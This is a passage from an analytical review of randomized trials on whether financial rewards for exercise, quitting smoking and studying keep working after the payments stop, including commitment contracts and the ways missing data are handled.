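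At Berkeley, where nearly everyone started out inactive, Acland and Levy found two clusters in the paid group. After payment ended, one cluster's attendance had hardly changed, and the other went to the gym about 1 to 1.5 more times a week. A threshold would produce this split, but so would some people discovering that they liked the gym and others that they didn't. The only characteristic the researchers found that predicted a large increase was agreeing beforehand that fitness is important.

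In both of Charness and Gneezy's experiments, students who went to the gym more often during the paid month also went more often afterwards. That doesn't show that more paid visits would have built a stronger habit, because keen students would go more often in both periods. Testing this would require randomly assigning people to different numbers of paid visits. Comparing the one-visit and eight-visit groups helps, but it doesn't show whether eight visits are enough for most people or whether twelve would work better.

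Royer and colleagues estimate that only about 35% of their program's cost paid for new exercise, while the rest rewarded exercise that employees would have done anyway. An employer that offered the money only to non-members would avoid paying existing gym users, and non-members also seem to keep up more of their added exercise after the payments end. But employees who already pay for a membership might reasonably consider this unfair, and some might cancel it to qualify for the next offer.

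## How many smokers stay abstinent after rewards end

The effect of payment seems to last longer for smoking than for exercise. In individual trials, between about 30% and all of the effect remained three to six months after the last payment.

The largest review of the evidence is *Incentives for smoking cessation* (Notley, Gentry and colleagues, 2025), from Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical research. It covers 48 randomized trials with nearly 22,000 smokers, plus 14 trials with pregnant smokers. The table shows how many people were abstinent at the last follow-up in the trials with usable data. The risk ratio is the percentage abstinent in the reward group divided by the percentage abstinent among controls.

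| Trials | With rewards | Controls | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 trials, 18,303 smokers | 10.8% | 7.1% | 1.52 (1.33 to 1.74) |
| 13 trials, 3,942 pregnant smokers | 13.3% | 6.2% | 2.13 (1.58 to 2.86) |

Rewards produced about 4 extra quitters for every 100 smokers offered them, or about 7 for every 100 pregnant smokers. Most people kept smoking with or without rewards. Notley and colleagues rate the certainty of both results as high, meaning they are very confident the true effects are close to these estimates. Many of the trials had weaknesses, but leaving out the weakest trials hardly changed the results.

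### Trials that had stopped paying

Of the 39 trials, 32 had stopped giving rewards before the last follow-up. The risk ratio in those trials was 1.46, compared with 1.63 in the seven that were still paying. This difference could easily be due to chance. Cochrane's *Can rewards help people quit smoking*, a plain-language summary of the review, concludes that the effect continues after rewards end.

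If 7.1% of controls quit, these ratios mean 3.3 extra quitters per 100 smokers in the trials that had stopped paying and 4.5 in those that had not. Because the two figures come from different trials, dividing 3.3 by 4.5 to get a retained share of 73% would be as unreliable as the 85% for walking.

The review also required only six months of follow-up, counted from the start of the program, so a trial that paid people for three months might have last tested them just three months after the payments stopped. The comparison is good evidence that some effect outlasts payment, but it gives little indication of how long that effect lasts.

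One trial in the review offered employees at workplaces around Bangkok the equivalent of $20 to $40, for up to three months. Nine months after the rewards ended, the rate of sustained abstinence was still higher in every incentive group than among controls.

### Employees at General Electric

In *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation* (2009), Volpp, Troxel and colleagues gave 878 General Electric employees information about programs for quitting. They also offered money to 436 of the employees: $100 for completing a program, $250 for quitting within six months and $400 for staying off cigarettes for another six months. The last payment came 9 or 12 months after the start, depending on when the person quit.

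At that point, 14.7% of the paid group and 5.0% of the controls had quit and stayed abstinent. Six months later, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%. The effect fell from 9.7 percentage points to 5.8, so 60% of it remained.

Some controls also relapsed, although they had no payment to lose. Of the 22 controls who were abstinent at the earlier test, 16 (73%) still were six months later, compared with 41 of 64 (64%) in the paid group. Because people in both groups relapsed, the risk ratio fell only from 2.9 to 2.6. The risk ratio in a review can therefore stay steady even when many people relapse.

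These figures leave out people who quit late. Among employees still smoking after six months, who could no longer earn the money for quitting, 5.9% of controls and 4.1% of the paid group quit in the next six months. Counting them would narrow the gap at the last payment from 9.7 points to about 8. The researchers give no later results for these people, so the retained share for all quitters is unknown.

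### Testing for smoking and counting missing people

Because people could earn money by falsely saying they have quit, most trials test for traces of smoking in the body, which is called biochemical verification. Volpp and colleagues measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in saliva or urine. Nicotine patches also raise cotinine, so the researchers tested patch users for two other tobacco compounds instead. Other trials measure carbon monoxide in the breath.

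These tests detect only recent smoking, so someone who stops for a few days may pass. Researchers have to rely on people's own accounts of the months between tests. In a British trial described by Notley and colleagues, researchers tested blood left over from routine care for some of the pregnant women who had passed an earlier test. The blood tests confirmed abstinence in 14 of 18 women in the reward group and 4 of 5 in the control group. People who stop briefly to earn a payment make the retained share look too small, as faked gym visits do.

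Researchers usually count anyone they can't reach or test as a smoker. People who have relapsed have a reason to avoid the test, so leaving out missing participants would make both groups look more successful than they were. But the rule can create a false difference between the groups if more people are missing from one. One pregnancy trial lost 36% of its reward group and 52% of its controls by two months after the birth. Suppose 20% of each group had quit, and the losses had nothing to do with smoking. The rule would then give quit rates of 12.8% with rewards and 9.6% without.

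Counting people who give no sample as smokers can exaggerate the decline after payment ends, because the paid group loses a reason to take the test. At the last payment in the General Electric trial, 2 people in the paid group and 5 controls said they were abstinent but gave no sample. Six months later, those numbers were 6 and 1. If everyone who had not admitted to a relapse was still abstinent, the retained share would be 79% instead of 60%. The true share is probably between the two.

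### Rewards and deposits

*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, by Halpern, French and colleagues, gives the full results of the 2015 trial in which most smokers turned down a deal that required a $150 deposit. The 2,538 participants were employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark or their relatives and friends. The last payment came six months after each person's chosen quit date. By then, 15.7% of those offered rewards had stayed abstinent, compared with 10.2% of those offered the deposit deal and 6.0% of controls.

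Among the roughly 14% of smokers who would accept either program, the researchers estimate that deposits raised abstinence by 13 percentage points more than rewards did, with a margin of error of about 10 points.

Six months after the last payment, roughly half of the quitters in every group, including the controls, tested negative again. The effect of rewards therefore fell by about half, from 9.7 points to about 5. The effect of the deposit deal fell from 4.2 points to about 2, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. Fewer of the people who said they had quit sent in a sample at this stage, so the true relapse rate may have been lower than the tests suggest. In self-reports, relapse was much less common and all the programs still did better than usual care.

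*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a stricter commitment contract with a bank in the Philippines. Smokers who signed put their own money into an account for six months. They got it back if a urine test found no sign of smoking; otherwise, the bank gave it to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed it. By the end, those who signed had deposited an average of about $11, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

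The researchers tested people again at twelve months, with only a day or two of notice. They no longer had deposits at stake, so they had little reason to cheat. When untested people are counted as smokers, the offer of a contract raised the pass rate by 3.3 percentage points at six months and 3.5 at twelve. The retained share is therefore just over 100%, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the true share could be very different.

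The people who signed did not do so well. Of the 29 who passed the first test, only 14 passed the second, along with 7 who had failed the first. The overall effect held up partly because people who had turned the contract down did better at the second test. In the largest of the trial's three rounds of recruitment, passes among those who signed fell from 14 to 9, while passes among those who declined rose from about 45 to 50. The offer alone may have encouraged some people to quit, as Giné and colleagues suggest, but the rise could also be chance. Either way, the result is weak evidence that the contract itself led to lasting abstinence. (Two of the researchers had roles at a company that offers commitment contracts online.)

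Two people who had signed the contract were still not smoking when interviewed three years after the bank introduced it, and both thought they would have quit eventually anyway. A third worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes. She refused them for fear of losing her savings, but relapsed after about a year.

### Low-income smokers in Oklahoma

Kendzor, Businelle and colleagues (2024), in *Financial Incentives for Smoking Cessation Among Socioeconomically Disadvantaged Adults*, studied 320 smokers who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. Everyone could get counseling and free medication, mostly nicotine patches with gum or lozenges. Half could also earn up to $250 in gift cards over 12 weeks by passing breath tests.

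Through week 12, the odds of abstinence were about three times as high in the reward group as among controls, after adjusting for factors such as age and cigarette dependence. At week 26, the odds ratio was 1.79 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 3.80), so the rewards may have had no effect by then, or an effect as large as before.

Only 65% of participants provided complete data at week 26, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers handled the missing data. Each pair of figures in the table shows the percentage abstinent with rewards and without.

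| Missing people | Week 12 | Week 26 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as smokers | 28.3% and 11.2% | 13.8% and 8.7% | 30% |
| Left out | 37.8% and 16.4% | 21.2% and 13.3% | 37% |
| Estimated | 35.8% and 14.9% | 23.5% and 12.1% | 55% |

The estimates in the last row use what the researchers knew about each missing person, such as earlier test results. With this method, which they had not planned in advance, the effect at week 26 is statistically significant. But the estimates imply that about 28% of the missing people in the reward group were abstinent, compared with 21% of those who came back. Among controls, the figures are 10% of the missing people and 13% of those who came back. It would be surprising if the missing people in the reward group had done better than those who came back, so the 55% deserves less weight than the other two figures.

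The end of the rewards may not explain all of the decline. The free nicotine replacement also ran out at week 12, and more of the final visits than the earlier ones took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when fewer participants were abstinent.

The next table compares the four trials, with missing people counted as smokers. Effects are in percentage points.

| Trial | Payment or deposit period | Effect at the end | Later effect | Time between | Retained share |
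|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volpp and colleagues | 9 or 12 months | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6 months | 60% |
| Halpern and colleagues, rewards | 6 months | 9.7 | About 5 | 6 months | About 50% |
| Giné and colleagues | 6 months | 3.3 | 3.5 | 6 months | 106% |
| Kendzor and colleagues | 12 weeks | 17.1 | 5.1 | 14 weeks | 30% |

None of the trials found that the paid group did worse than the controls after the rewards ended, so they provide no evidence that crowding out outweighed the benefits.

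### Why quitting may last longer than exercising

Someone who stops smoking has to get through withdrawal. *Financial incentives for smoking cessation in low-income smokers*, the plan for another trial, argues that a reward must make up for symptoms such as craving, depression and weight gain, and for losing an activity the smoker valued. Once withdrawal fades, staying off cigarettes takes no time, whereas a gym visit still takes an hour or more however fit the person is.

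Suppose that not smoking causes someone 6 units of discomfort a day at first and 3 after three months, and that the health benefits seem worth 4.8 today. A payment of 2 a day is enough to get them started, and by the time it ends they no longer need it. If the discomfort of a gym visit falls only from 6 to 5 over the same period, the same payment gets the person to the gym, but they stop going when it ends. Also, the smoking habit wears off during the paid months, while a gym program has to build a new habit.

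Notley and colleagues similarly suggest that the effect of rewards lasts because rewards support people through the hardest weeks, after which the risk of relapse falls. Earlier research cited by Volpp and colleagues fits this explanation. It found that most relapses happen within a month of quitting and about 90% within six months, and that someone who has been abstinent for a year has about a 95% chance of staying abstinent over a 20-month period.

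But relapse rates would fall over time even if abstinence never got easier for anyone, because the people most likely to relapse do so early. If half of all quitters had a 40% chance of relapsing each month and the other half had a 2% chance, 21% would relapse in the first month. After six months, only about 4% of those still abstinent would relapse in the next month, because nearly all of them would belong to the low-risk half.

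Payments may keep some people at high risk of relapse abstinent until the payments end. If so, relapse should be higher than usual afterward. In the General Electric trial, 36% of the paid quitters, who had already been abstinent for about six months, relapsed or went missing in the six months after the last payment, compared with 27% of the controls. Both rates are higher than earlier research would suggest, but the groups were too small to tell whether paid quitters relapse more. At CVS Caremark, the relapse rate was about the same with and without rewards.

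The shares retained in smoking and exercise programs are also harder to compare than they appear. The smoking programs ran for 12 weeks to a year, whereas most gym programs paid people for about a month, and some of the smoking rewards were several times larger. Smoking trials count people as either abstinent or not, so someone who goes back to smoking half as many cigarettes as before counts as a failure, while someone who goes to the gym half as often still adds to the average. A gym program that paid people for six months would allow a fairer comparison.

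### Relapse after birth

Pregnancy is a hard test of whether abstinence lasts, because a strong reason to quit, protecting the unborn baby, ends with the birth. In 10 trials reviewed by Notley and colleagues, women offered rewards were 2.78 times as likely as controls to be abstinent at the end of pregnancy. At the longest follow-up, they were 2.13 times as likely.

This looks like a moderate decline, but the first figure comes from 10 trials and the second from 13. The second figure also includes some results from the end of pregnancy, because only nine of the 14 pregnancy trials followed women after the birth. Notley and colleagues add that trials rarely report how many individual quitters relapse.

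In a 2023 review by Kock and colleagues, women offered rewards were 2.43 times as likely as controls to be abstinent late in pregnancy, and 1.93 times as likely after the rewards stopped. The effect seems to have lasted beyond the birth and the end of the rewards, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 1.08 to 3.46, so the lasting effect could be almost nothing or larger than the estimate for late pregnancy.

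## Whether students keep studying after rewards end

A year after rewards for studying ended, some students were still doing better than controls, while others did worse within months. It is harder to tell whether students kept studying, because researchers usually have only grades or test scores for the later period. These can stay higher because students learned more while the reward was on offer, even if they went back to studying as little as before.

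### Lasting effort and lasting learning

A student who learned fractions last year can use them in this year's mathematics class without studying any harder. Suppose students normally study 10 hours a week, and a payment raises this to 14 hours for one year. Each extra weekly hour adds 2 points to that year's exam score, and half of the first year's gain carries over to the second year's exam. The table shows how far the paid group would be ahead of the control group.

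| Weekly study in year 2, after payment | Lead in year 1 exam | Lead in year 2 exam |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | 8 points | 12 points |
| 10 hours, the same as controls | 8 points | 4 points |
| 9 hours | 8 points | 2 points |

If the paid group goes back to 10 hours, the retained share is 50% for exam scores but zero for hours. If the group drops to 9 hours, the payment has made these students study less than the controls, yet they still score higher. So a lead in a later exam shows that students learned something, but it doesn't show that they formed a study habit, and students can have that lead even if they have lost motivation.

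Attendance, homework and study hours measure effort more directly. Course grades can reflect both effort and knowledge, because teachers may give credit for completed work.

### Higher grades and exam scores a year later

In *The Effect of Performance-Based Incentives on Educational Achievement*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2016) offered monthly rewards to ninth-graders at two high schools near Chicago where fewer than half of new students graduated. They randomly assigned 802 students to the rewards and 193 to a control group. Each month for eight months, students qualified if they had no more than one unexcused absence, no all-day suspensions and at least a C in every class. In two of the months, they also had to reach grade level on a reading test or improve on their earlier score. Students who qualified earned either $50 or about a one-in-ten chance of $500. In half of the reward groups,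 the money went to a parent, though the researchers often saw parents hand it straight to their children.

The rewards mainly helped students who were already close to qualifying. The table shows how many percentage points the program added to the share of students with at least a C in every class.

| Year | All students | Students near the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (paid) | 8.3 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 12.0 |
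| 3 | −0.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 5.5 |

Among students near the standard, 82% of the effect remained in year 2, the year after payment ended, and a little over a third remained in each of the next two years. The year 2 gain has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is only just distinguishable from zero. The later gains could be due to chance.

The program did not raise graduation rates. Levitt and colleagues would have projected one extra graduate for roughly every $1,200 spent if they had looked only at the first two years, so a shorter study would have made the program look cost-effective. The yearly figures cover only students who were still enrolled, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups in how many left.

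It isn't clear what the students near the standard did differently. During the paid year they got fewer Ds and more As, but their reading test results did not improve, and they were slightly less likely than controls to meet the attendance requirement. They probably raised their grades through coursework, such as handing in missing assignments, rather than better attendance. Some teachers may also have graded generously when money was at stake, but that would not explain higher grades a year later. The follow-up covers only grades and graduation, so the gain in year 2 could come from better study habits or from having understood the first year's material.

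Kremer, Miguel and Thornton (2009), in *Incentives to Learn*, found a lasting gain in exam scores among girls in western Kenya. They randomly chose 64 of 127 primary schools in Busia and Teso districts for a scholarship program. Sixth-grade girls in the chosen schools competed within their district on exam results. The top 15% won $6.40 for school fees and $12.80 for supplies in each of the next two years, and were recognized at a school assembly. One group competed in 2001 and another in 2002.

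In the year they competed, girls in the program schools scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than girls in the comparison schools, and 0.25 higher in Busia. Seventh-graders in Kenya typically score about one standard deviation above sixth-graders on the same exam, so the Busia gain equaled roughly a quarter of a year of schooling.

A year later, the first group was still ahead by 0.12 standard deviations overall and by 0.24 in Busia, or 80% and 96% of the earlier gains. These percentages are rough because the earlier gains are averages across both groups of girls, while the later ones cover only the first. The later overall gain could also be due to chance, though the gain in Busia probably isn't.

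The researchers could not detect an effect in Teso, but the experiment there was disrupted. Lightning killed seven pupils at a school where the charity running the scholarships had another project. Some people blamed the charity, and several schools pulled out. In the first group, only 62% of girls in Teso's program schools took the exam, compared with 76% in the comparison schools, and the missing girls in program schools included many who had done well before. The true effect could therefore have been positive, zero or negative.

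The Kenyan results after the competition measure learning and provide little evidence about effort. The rewards had not entirely stopped, because the winners were receiving their scholarships and a second group of girls was competing in the same schools. Teacher attendance in Busia was also 7 percentage points higher in program schools than in comparison schools in 2002, so teachers were absent about half as often. Many of them taught several grades, so girls who had finished competing could still benefit.

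Kremer and colleagues found no sign in student surveys that the scholarships had weakened the desire to learn. However, they examined study behavior in the second group during the year those girls were competing, so this is weak evidence about what happens after the rewards end.

The gains in test scores persisted five years after the program, according to *Girls Scholarship Program in Kenya*, a summary by IPA, the research organization that carried out the study. Friedman, Kremer and colleagues (2016) report in *Education as Liberation?* that the program also increased secondary schooling. Some of the girls' lead after five years may therefore come from extra schooling rather than from what they learned in sixth grade.

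### Lower attendance after a reward

The clearest evidence on effort comes from *Unintended consequences of rewards for student attendance* (Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues, 2016), an experiment with 799 third-graders in 68 classes that a charity ran in the slums of Ahmedabad, India. In randomly selected classes, a supervisor promised two pencils and an animal-shaped eraser to every child who attended more than 33 of the next 39 school days. The supervisor also explained why attendance mattered and put up a chart on which the teacher marked each child's attendance. In the other classes, teachers kept the same chart out of sight.

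Investigators visited each class unannounced and recorded who was there. During the reward period, the scheme raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points. One month after the rewards ended, the difference was 1.4 points, and after two months it was −3.4 points. Neither later difference was statistically significant.

The average combines different results for two groups of children. Two months after the reward, children who had been in class at the investigators' first visit, early in the school year, attended as often as comparable controls. For children who had been absent at that visit, Visaria and colleagues estimate that the scheme lowered attendance by 13.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13. If that drop lasted through the final two months of school, each of these children missed about eight extra days.

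The attendance figures for the 203 children who were absent at the first visit are a reason for caution. The "before" column averages two later visits made before the scheme began.

| Children absent at the first visit | Before | During | One month after | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward classes | 76.8% | 88.4% | 75.8% | 65.3% |
| Control classes | 66.2% | 68.5% | 63.0% | 68.5% |

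Two months after the reward, attendance was only about 3 points lower in the reward classes than in the control classes. The estimated drop of 13.9 points is much larger because it also subtracts the reward classes' 10.6-point lead from before the scheme. Subtracting that lead is right if it reflected a lasting difference between the children. If it was partly chance on the days of the two visits, some of it would have disappeared anyway, and the true harm is smaller. The San Diego gym experiment had a similar problem because its groups started at different levels.

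The children who had been absent at the first visit also did worse on an outside test of mathematics and science at the end of the year. They scored 0.59 standard deviations below comparable controls, after adjusting for their results the year before. Eight missed days seem too few to explain such a large gap. The children did worse on many of the harder questions, but there was no clear difference on the simplest ones. Children who had learned less would show this pattern, but so would children who gave up more quickly when a question looked difficult.

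The evidence that these children lost interest in school is weaker. Among all the children absent at the first visit, the reward did not reliably change how much they said they liked mathematics or science. Liking for mathematics clearly dropped only among 60 children absent at both the first and last visits. That comparison is hard to interpret because the reward may have affected who was absent at the last visit. If it kept away some children who disliked school, the comparison would include them but leave out similar children in the control group who still attended.

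### Results at college and university

Researchers can pay students for their grades in one university course and then see how they do in the next, when no reward is offered. Campos-Mercade, Thiemann and Wengström (2025), in *Performance Incentives in Education*, studied 425 economics students at Lund University in Sweden who had just finished a microeconomics course and were starting seven weeks of macroeconomics. The researchers offered some students about $220 for a grade of C or better and others about $440 for an A. A third group chose between these two offers, and a control group got neither.

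The offers lowered macroeconomics scores by 0.20 standard deviations on average and by 0.30 among students assigned the A target. Students had expected the offers to raise their scores. In the two unrewarded courses that followed, the average differences were −0.02 and −0.07 standard deviations, and either could be due to chance. Campos-Mercade and colleagues conclude that the offers did harm only in the rewarded course.

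That conclusion is reasonable for the offers as a whole but less certain for the A target. Students assigned that target scored 0.15 and 0.20 standard deviations below the controls in the next two courses, half to two-thirds of the original harm. The margins of error were about 0.3, so the harm could have vanished or lasted in full. Only 83% of the students took the first later exam, and 68% took the second.

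The Lund experiment also shows why exam scores are a poor substitute for measures of effort. Students with an offer did worse on the macroeconomics exam than the controls, but they did not report studying less during the course, and in one of three weekly surveys they reported studying about 2.4 hours more. The researchers did not survey study hours in the later courses, so nobody knows whether the offers changed how hard students worked after the offers ended.

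In Texas, a much larger program appears to have had benefits that lasted into adulthood. *Do College-Preparatory Programs Improve Long-Term Outcomes?* (Jackson, 2014) studied payments for passing Advanced Placement exams, which high school students take after college-level courses. Most colleges give credit for a passing score. Students in their last two years of high school earned $100 to $500 for each exam they passed, and their teachers earned similar amounts for each pass. The program also trained teachers, changed the curriculum in earlier grades and ran extra preparation sessions.

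After schools adopted the program, more of their students stayed in college beyond the first and second years, and they earned higher wages as adults. There was little evidence that college degrees increased overall, but among Hispanic students the share with a degree rose by about 2.5 percentage points and earnings rose by 11%.

Interested schools joined a list and waited for a private donor, so they were not assigned to the program at random. Jackson therefore compared changes at schools that had found a donor with changes over the same years at schools that had not adopted the program. By 2008, 58 schools had joined the program. The data covered over 290,000 students, according to a summary of the working paper, *Do College-Prep Programs Improve Long-Term Outcomes?* Some outcomes were already changing before schools joined, which could make the program look more effective than it was,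 so Jackson relies only on results that remain after accounting for those trends.

These outcomes don't directly measure effort or learning. College credits earned in high school bring students closer to a degree, which gives them a reason to stay. Jackson argues that extra exam passes alone can't explain the results, and that students who failed the exams probably also gained from working harder and being taught better. An earlier version of the research, *The Effects of an Incentive-Based High-School Intervention on College Outcomes*, found higher college grades, even among students who would have gone to college anyway, but well-prepared students can get better grades without more effort.

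The program also paid teachers, so the payments to students were only part of it. One English teacher in Dallas had 6 students pass in the year before the program began. Eight years later, 49 of her students passed, and she earned $11,550 from the program. The long-term effects were largest in schools with high rewards and in schools that already offered these courses. This suggests that the money mattered, but we can't tell from it how much of the effect came from paying students and how much from paying teachers.

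Two other studies combined payments with support. At a Canadian university, Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos (2009) offered first-year students rewards for good grades, with and without academic services. Jackson reports that cash plus the services raised women's grades. Levitt and colleagues count the study among the experiments with gains after the rewards ended. These gains were also in grades, so they don't show whether the women studied more. In a later Canadian experiment, Angrist, Oreopoulos and Williams found little or no overall effect after payment ended.

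Rodríguez-Planas (2012) followed participants in the Quantum Opportunity Program, which gave American high school students mentoring, educational services and payments. It cost about $26,000 per participant, 65 times the $400 that a student near Chicago could expect to earn in a year. Levitt and colleagues report that women benefited in education and employment in the short and long run, while men gained little and did worse on some measures of risky behavior. Visaria and colleagues add that the benefits shrank over time. Since the mentoring and services also ended, the decline can't be attributed to the loss of the payments alone.

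The table sets out what researchers measured once students could no longer earn the reward.

| Study | Later measure | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Levitt and colleagues | Course grades, graduation | Effort and learning mixed |
| Kremer and colleagues | Exam scores | Mostly learning |
| Visaria and colleagues | Attendance, test scores | Effort, then learning and effort on the test |
| Campos-Mercade and colleagues | Exam scores in the next two courses | Mostly learning |
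| Jackson | Staying in college, degrees, wages | Neither directly |
| Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos | University grades | Effort and learning mixed |
| Rodríguez-Planas | Education, employment, risky behavior | Neither directly |

### How close students were to the target

A reward with a cutoff motivates students most when they are close to reaching it. Students who are far ahead will earn it anyway, and those far behind may decide it isn't worth trying. In the Chicago experiment, the rewards had no clear effect on students well above or well below the standard, even during the paid year, so those students had little improvement to keep once the rewards ended.

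Other experiments suggest that a target far above a student's current level can do harm. In Lund, the A target lowered scores by 0.38 standard deviations among students who had earned a C or lower in the previous course. Campos-Mercade and colleagues describe two earlier university experiments in which rewards also harmed weaker students. Leuven, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2010) found that a reward for passing the first year helped stronger students and hurt weaker ones. Campos-Mercade and Wengström (2020) found that only students just below the target grade gained, while weaker students further from it did worse in the longer run.

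But distance from the target can't explain all the results in Kenya. Girls who had scored in the bottom half on an earlier exam had only about a 3% to 5% chance of winning, yet their scores rose by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations in the year they competed. Girls in the top quarter, who had a 55% chance, gained nothing on average. Boys in Busia, who could not win, gained about 0.15, though that estimate is less certain. These results make more sense if the program improved teaching for the whole class than if each girl was responding to her own chance of a scholarship.

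Students far from the target don't always do worse later, either. Levitt and colleagues do not report later results separately for these students in their study near Chicago, but the averages can be used to estimate them roughly. The students were about 3 percentage points more likely than controls to have at least a C in every class in year 2, and about 4 points less likely in year 3. Both differences are small for a group of this size, and they show no consistent harm.

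### Discouragement after a missed reward

Visaria and colleagues suggest that failing to earn the reward may have discouraged some children in Ahmedabad. Among children absent at the first visit, the scheme lowered attendance two months later by 16.8 points for those who had missed the target, a marginally significant drop. Attendance did not fall significantly for those who had met it.

This comparison is suggestive but flawed. Among children who had been absent at the first visit, 45% met the target in the reward classes, compared with 30% in the control classes, so the reward evidently helped some children meet the target. Those who still missed it were therefore probably harder to motivate than the control children who missed it, and their attendance might have declined more even without the disappointment. A better study would compare children in the reward classes who attended 34 days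 and earned the reward with those who attended 33 and missed it. These two groups should be much alike, but the study would need many more children near the cutoff.

The timing of the evidence on confidence also fits this explanation poorly. Among children who had been absent at the first visit, those in reward classes gave lower predictions than those in control classes of how well another child would do on a hard sum. The investigators asked this during the reward period, before anyone had received a prize, so the end of the reward can't have caused the lower predictions. Some children may already have known that they would miss out, since a sixth absence disqualified them from the prize. The public chart may also have embarrassed children who were often away, with or without a prize.

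Missing a reward doesn't always discourage students for long. In a typical month near Chicago, about 70% of the students who could earn the reward failed to qualify, and they showed no consistent harm later. They could try again every month, and staff called to encourage them and explain how to improve. The children in Ahmedabad had one target over 39 school days and no second chance. These differences could matter more than the failure itself, but the students also differed in age and circumstances, and no experiment here varied only the number of chances.

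Students in Lund may have become discouraged because they aimed too high. Those assigned the A target were over 50 percentage points more likely than controls to say they were aiming for an A, but only 5% of all exam takers earned one. Their reported interest and motivation did not fall reliably during the course, and neither did their homework scores. Campos-Mercade and colleagues suggest that students either lost heart close to the exam, when they realized they would fall short, or performed badly under pressure.

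If an unrealistic target caused the harm, students should recover once the target is removed, as most of the students in Lund seem to have done. Children who concluded that they were bad at school could take longer. This difference would help reconcile the two experiments, but it is a guess, because the researchers in Lund did not track students' confidence into their next courses and those in Ahmedabad did not follow the children into the next school year.

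Crowding out fits the pattern in Ahmedabad less well. The children who were present at the first visit probably had more enjoyment to lose, yet they attended as often as the control group after the reward ended.

### Whether teachers and schools kept rewarding effort

Other rewards for studying can continue or even grow after the payments stop. A student who has caught up in mathematics finds the next lesson easier, gets better grades and may receive more attention from the teacher. The student may then keep working without having formed a habit in either the economist's or the psychologist's sense.

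The best evidence for this comes from Kenya, where teachers came to work more often. Kremer and colleagues cite an Indian study in which a 10-point rise in teacher attendance increased test scores by 0.10 standard deviations. They calculate that if the same were true in Busia, better teacher attendance would explain a little under half of the girls' gain and almost all of the boys'. One teacher said that parents had begun to "ask teachers to work hard" so that their daughters could win. The girls also still had a reason to study, because admission to secondary school depended on an exam at the end of eighth grade.

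In Texas, students moved on to colleges where better preparation could raise their grades and exam credits counted toward a degree. The surroundings changed less in Ahmedabad. The scheme rewarded only the children, so teachers had nothing to gain from higher attendance, and nobody made further announcements about it after handing out the prizes. Near Chicago, the monthly meetings, progress reports and phone calls stopped when the money did. Students still needed passing grades to graduate, but before the program that requirement had not been enough to keep many of them on track.

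This explanation accounts for the lasting gains in Kenya and Texas better than a study habit does, but it can't explain why attendance in Ahmedabad would fall below that of the controls, whose teachers had no extra incentives either. It also doesn't settle why grades near Chicago stayed higher for a year with no payments or phone calls. Students there may have learned how to manage their schoolwork, or a stronger first year may have made the second year's work easier, in which case the advantage would shrink as the material moved on.

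## Whether the form of payment changes how long effects last

Most of the exercise programs described so far paid a fixed amount for each visit or target and stopped paying on a set date. Other experiments changed the terms of the payment to see whether more of the effect would last. The most promising result came from offering people a commitment contract once the payments ended, although only about 43 people signed one. Paying only for visits at a planned time seems to have made the effect fade slightly faster, and paying extra at the start didn't help.

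### A commitment contract after the payments

The company experiment by Royer and colleagues, in which payment alone had little lasting effect, included another 346 employees who got an extra offer after their four paid weeks. They could pledge not to go more than 14 days in a row without visiting the company gym over the next eight weeks. Each person chose how much of their own money to stake, and the money went to charity if they broke the pledge. The payment-only employees got a nearly identical email that encouraged the same goal but didn't mention staking money. Any difference between the groups should come from the offer to stake money, not the encouragement.

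The payments were supposed to get people started, and the contract to counter the present bias that comes back at every visit. The person in the earlier example thinks going next week is a good idea, but a visit today falls 1.2 short of being worthwhile. They might sign a contract under which they lose more than 1.2 if they skip next week's visit. When the day comes, the risk of that loss is enough to get them to the gym.

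The table shows how many percentage points each program added to the share of employees who visited the gym in a given week.

| Program | Weeks 1–4, paid | Weeks 5–13 | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment only | 18 | 3 | 17% |
| Payment, then the contract offer | 20 | 9 | 45% |

From week 14 to week 52, after all the contracts had ended, attendance was still about 25% higher in the group offered contracts than in the control group. Royer and colleagues report in the published version that the difference was detectable several years after the payments.

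The offer had a surprisingly large effect given that only 12.4% of the employees accepted it, staking an average of $58. In weeks 5 to 13, it raised weekly attendance by about 6 percentage points, or 21 extra people a week out of 346. If all of the effect came from the 43 or so who signed the contract, it must have raised their chance of visiting in a given week by about 48 percentage points on average.

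That is possible, because someone who would otherwise never go adds 50 points by making the minimum of one visit every two weeks. Royer and colleagues make the same check and conclude that the size of the effect is sensible.

But many of the people who signed would have gone anyway. Existing gym members signed far more often than non-members (23% versus 6%). Employees who already exercised regularly signed about as often as the rest, and the offer did not noticeably change how much they exercised. Only 63% of those who signed kept their pledge. For the average increase to reach 48 points, some signers must have gone nearly every week when they would otherwise have hardly gone at all. The increase would have to be even larger among non-members. The offer raised their weekly attendance by about 4 points, after adjusting for how often they went during the paid month, so those who signed would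 have to average an increase of about 67 points.

Some of the effect may therefore have come from people who turned the contract down, as may have happened with the smokers in the Philippines who were offered a deposit contract. Chance may also have contributed, since the group that later got the offer was already responding slightly more to the payments before anyone had heard of a contract. Still, chance alone would rarely produce a gap in weekly attendance as large as the one in weeks 5 to 13 (p = 0.002). Women and older employees signed more often than men and younger employees, and the offer also had larger effects on them, which suggests that the contracts caused much of the effect.

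Royer and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect outlasted the contracts. People may have gone on to make commitments of their own, or a habit may need more than one month to form. The effect among existing members had disappeared by month 11, so any effect after that came from employees who had been new to the gym.

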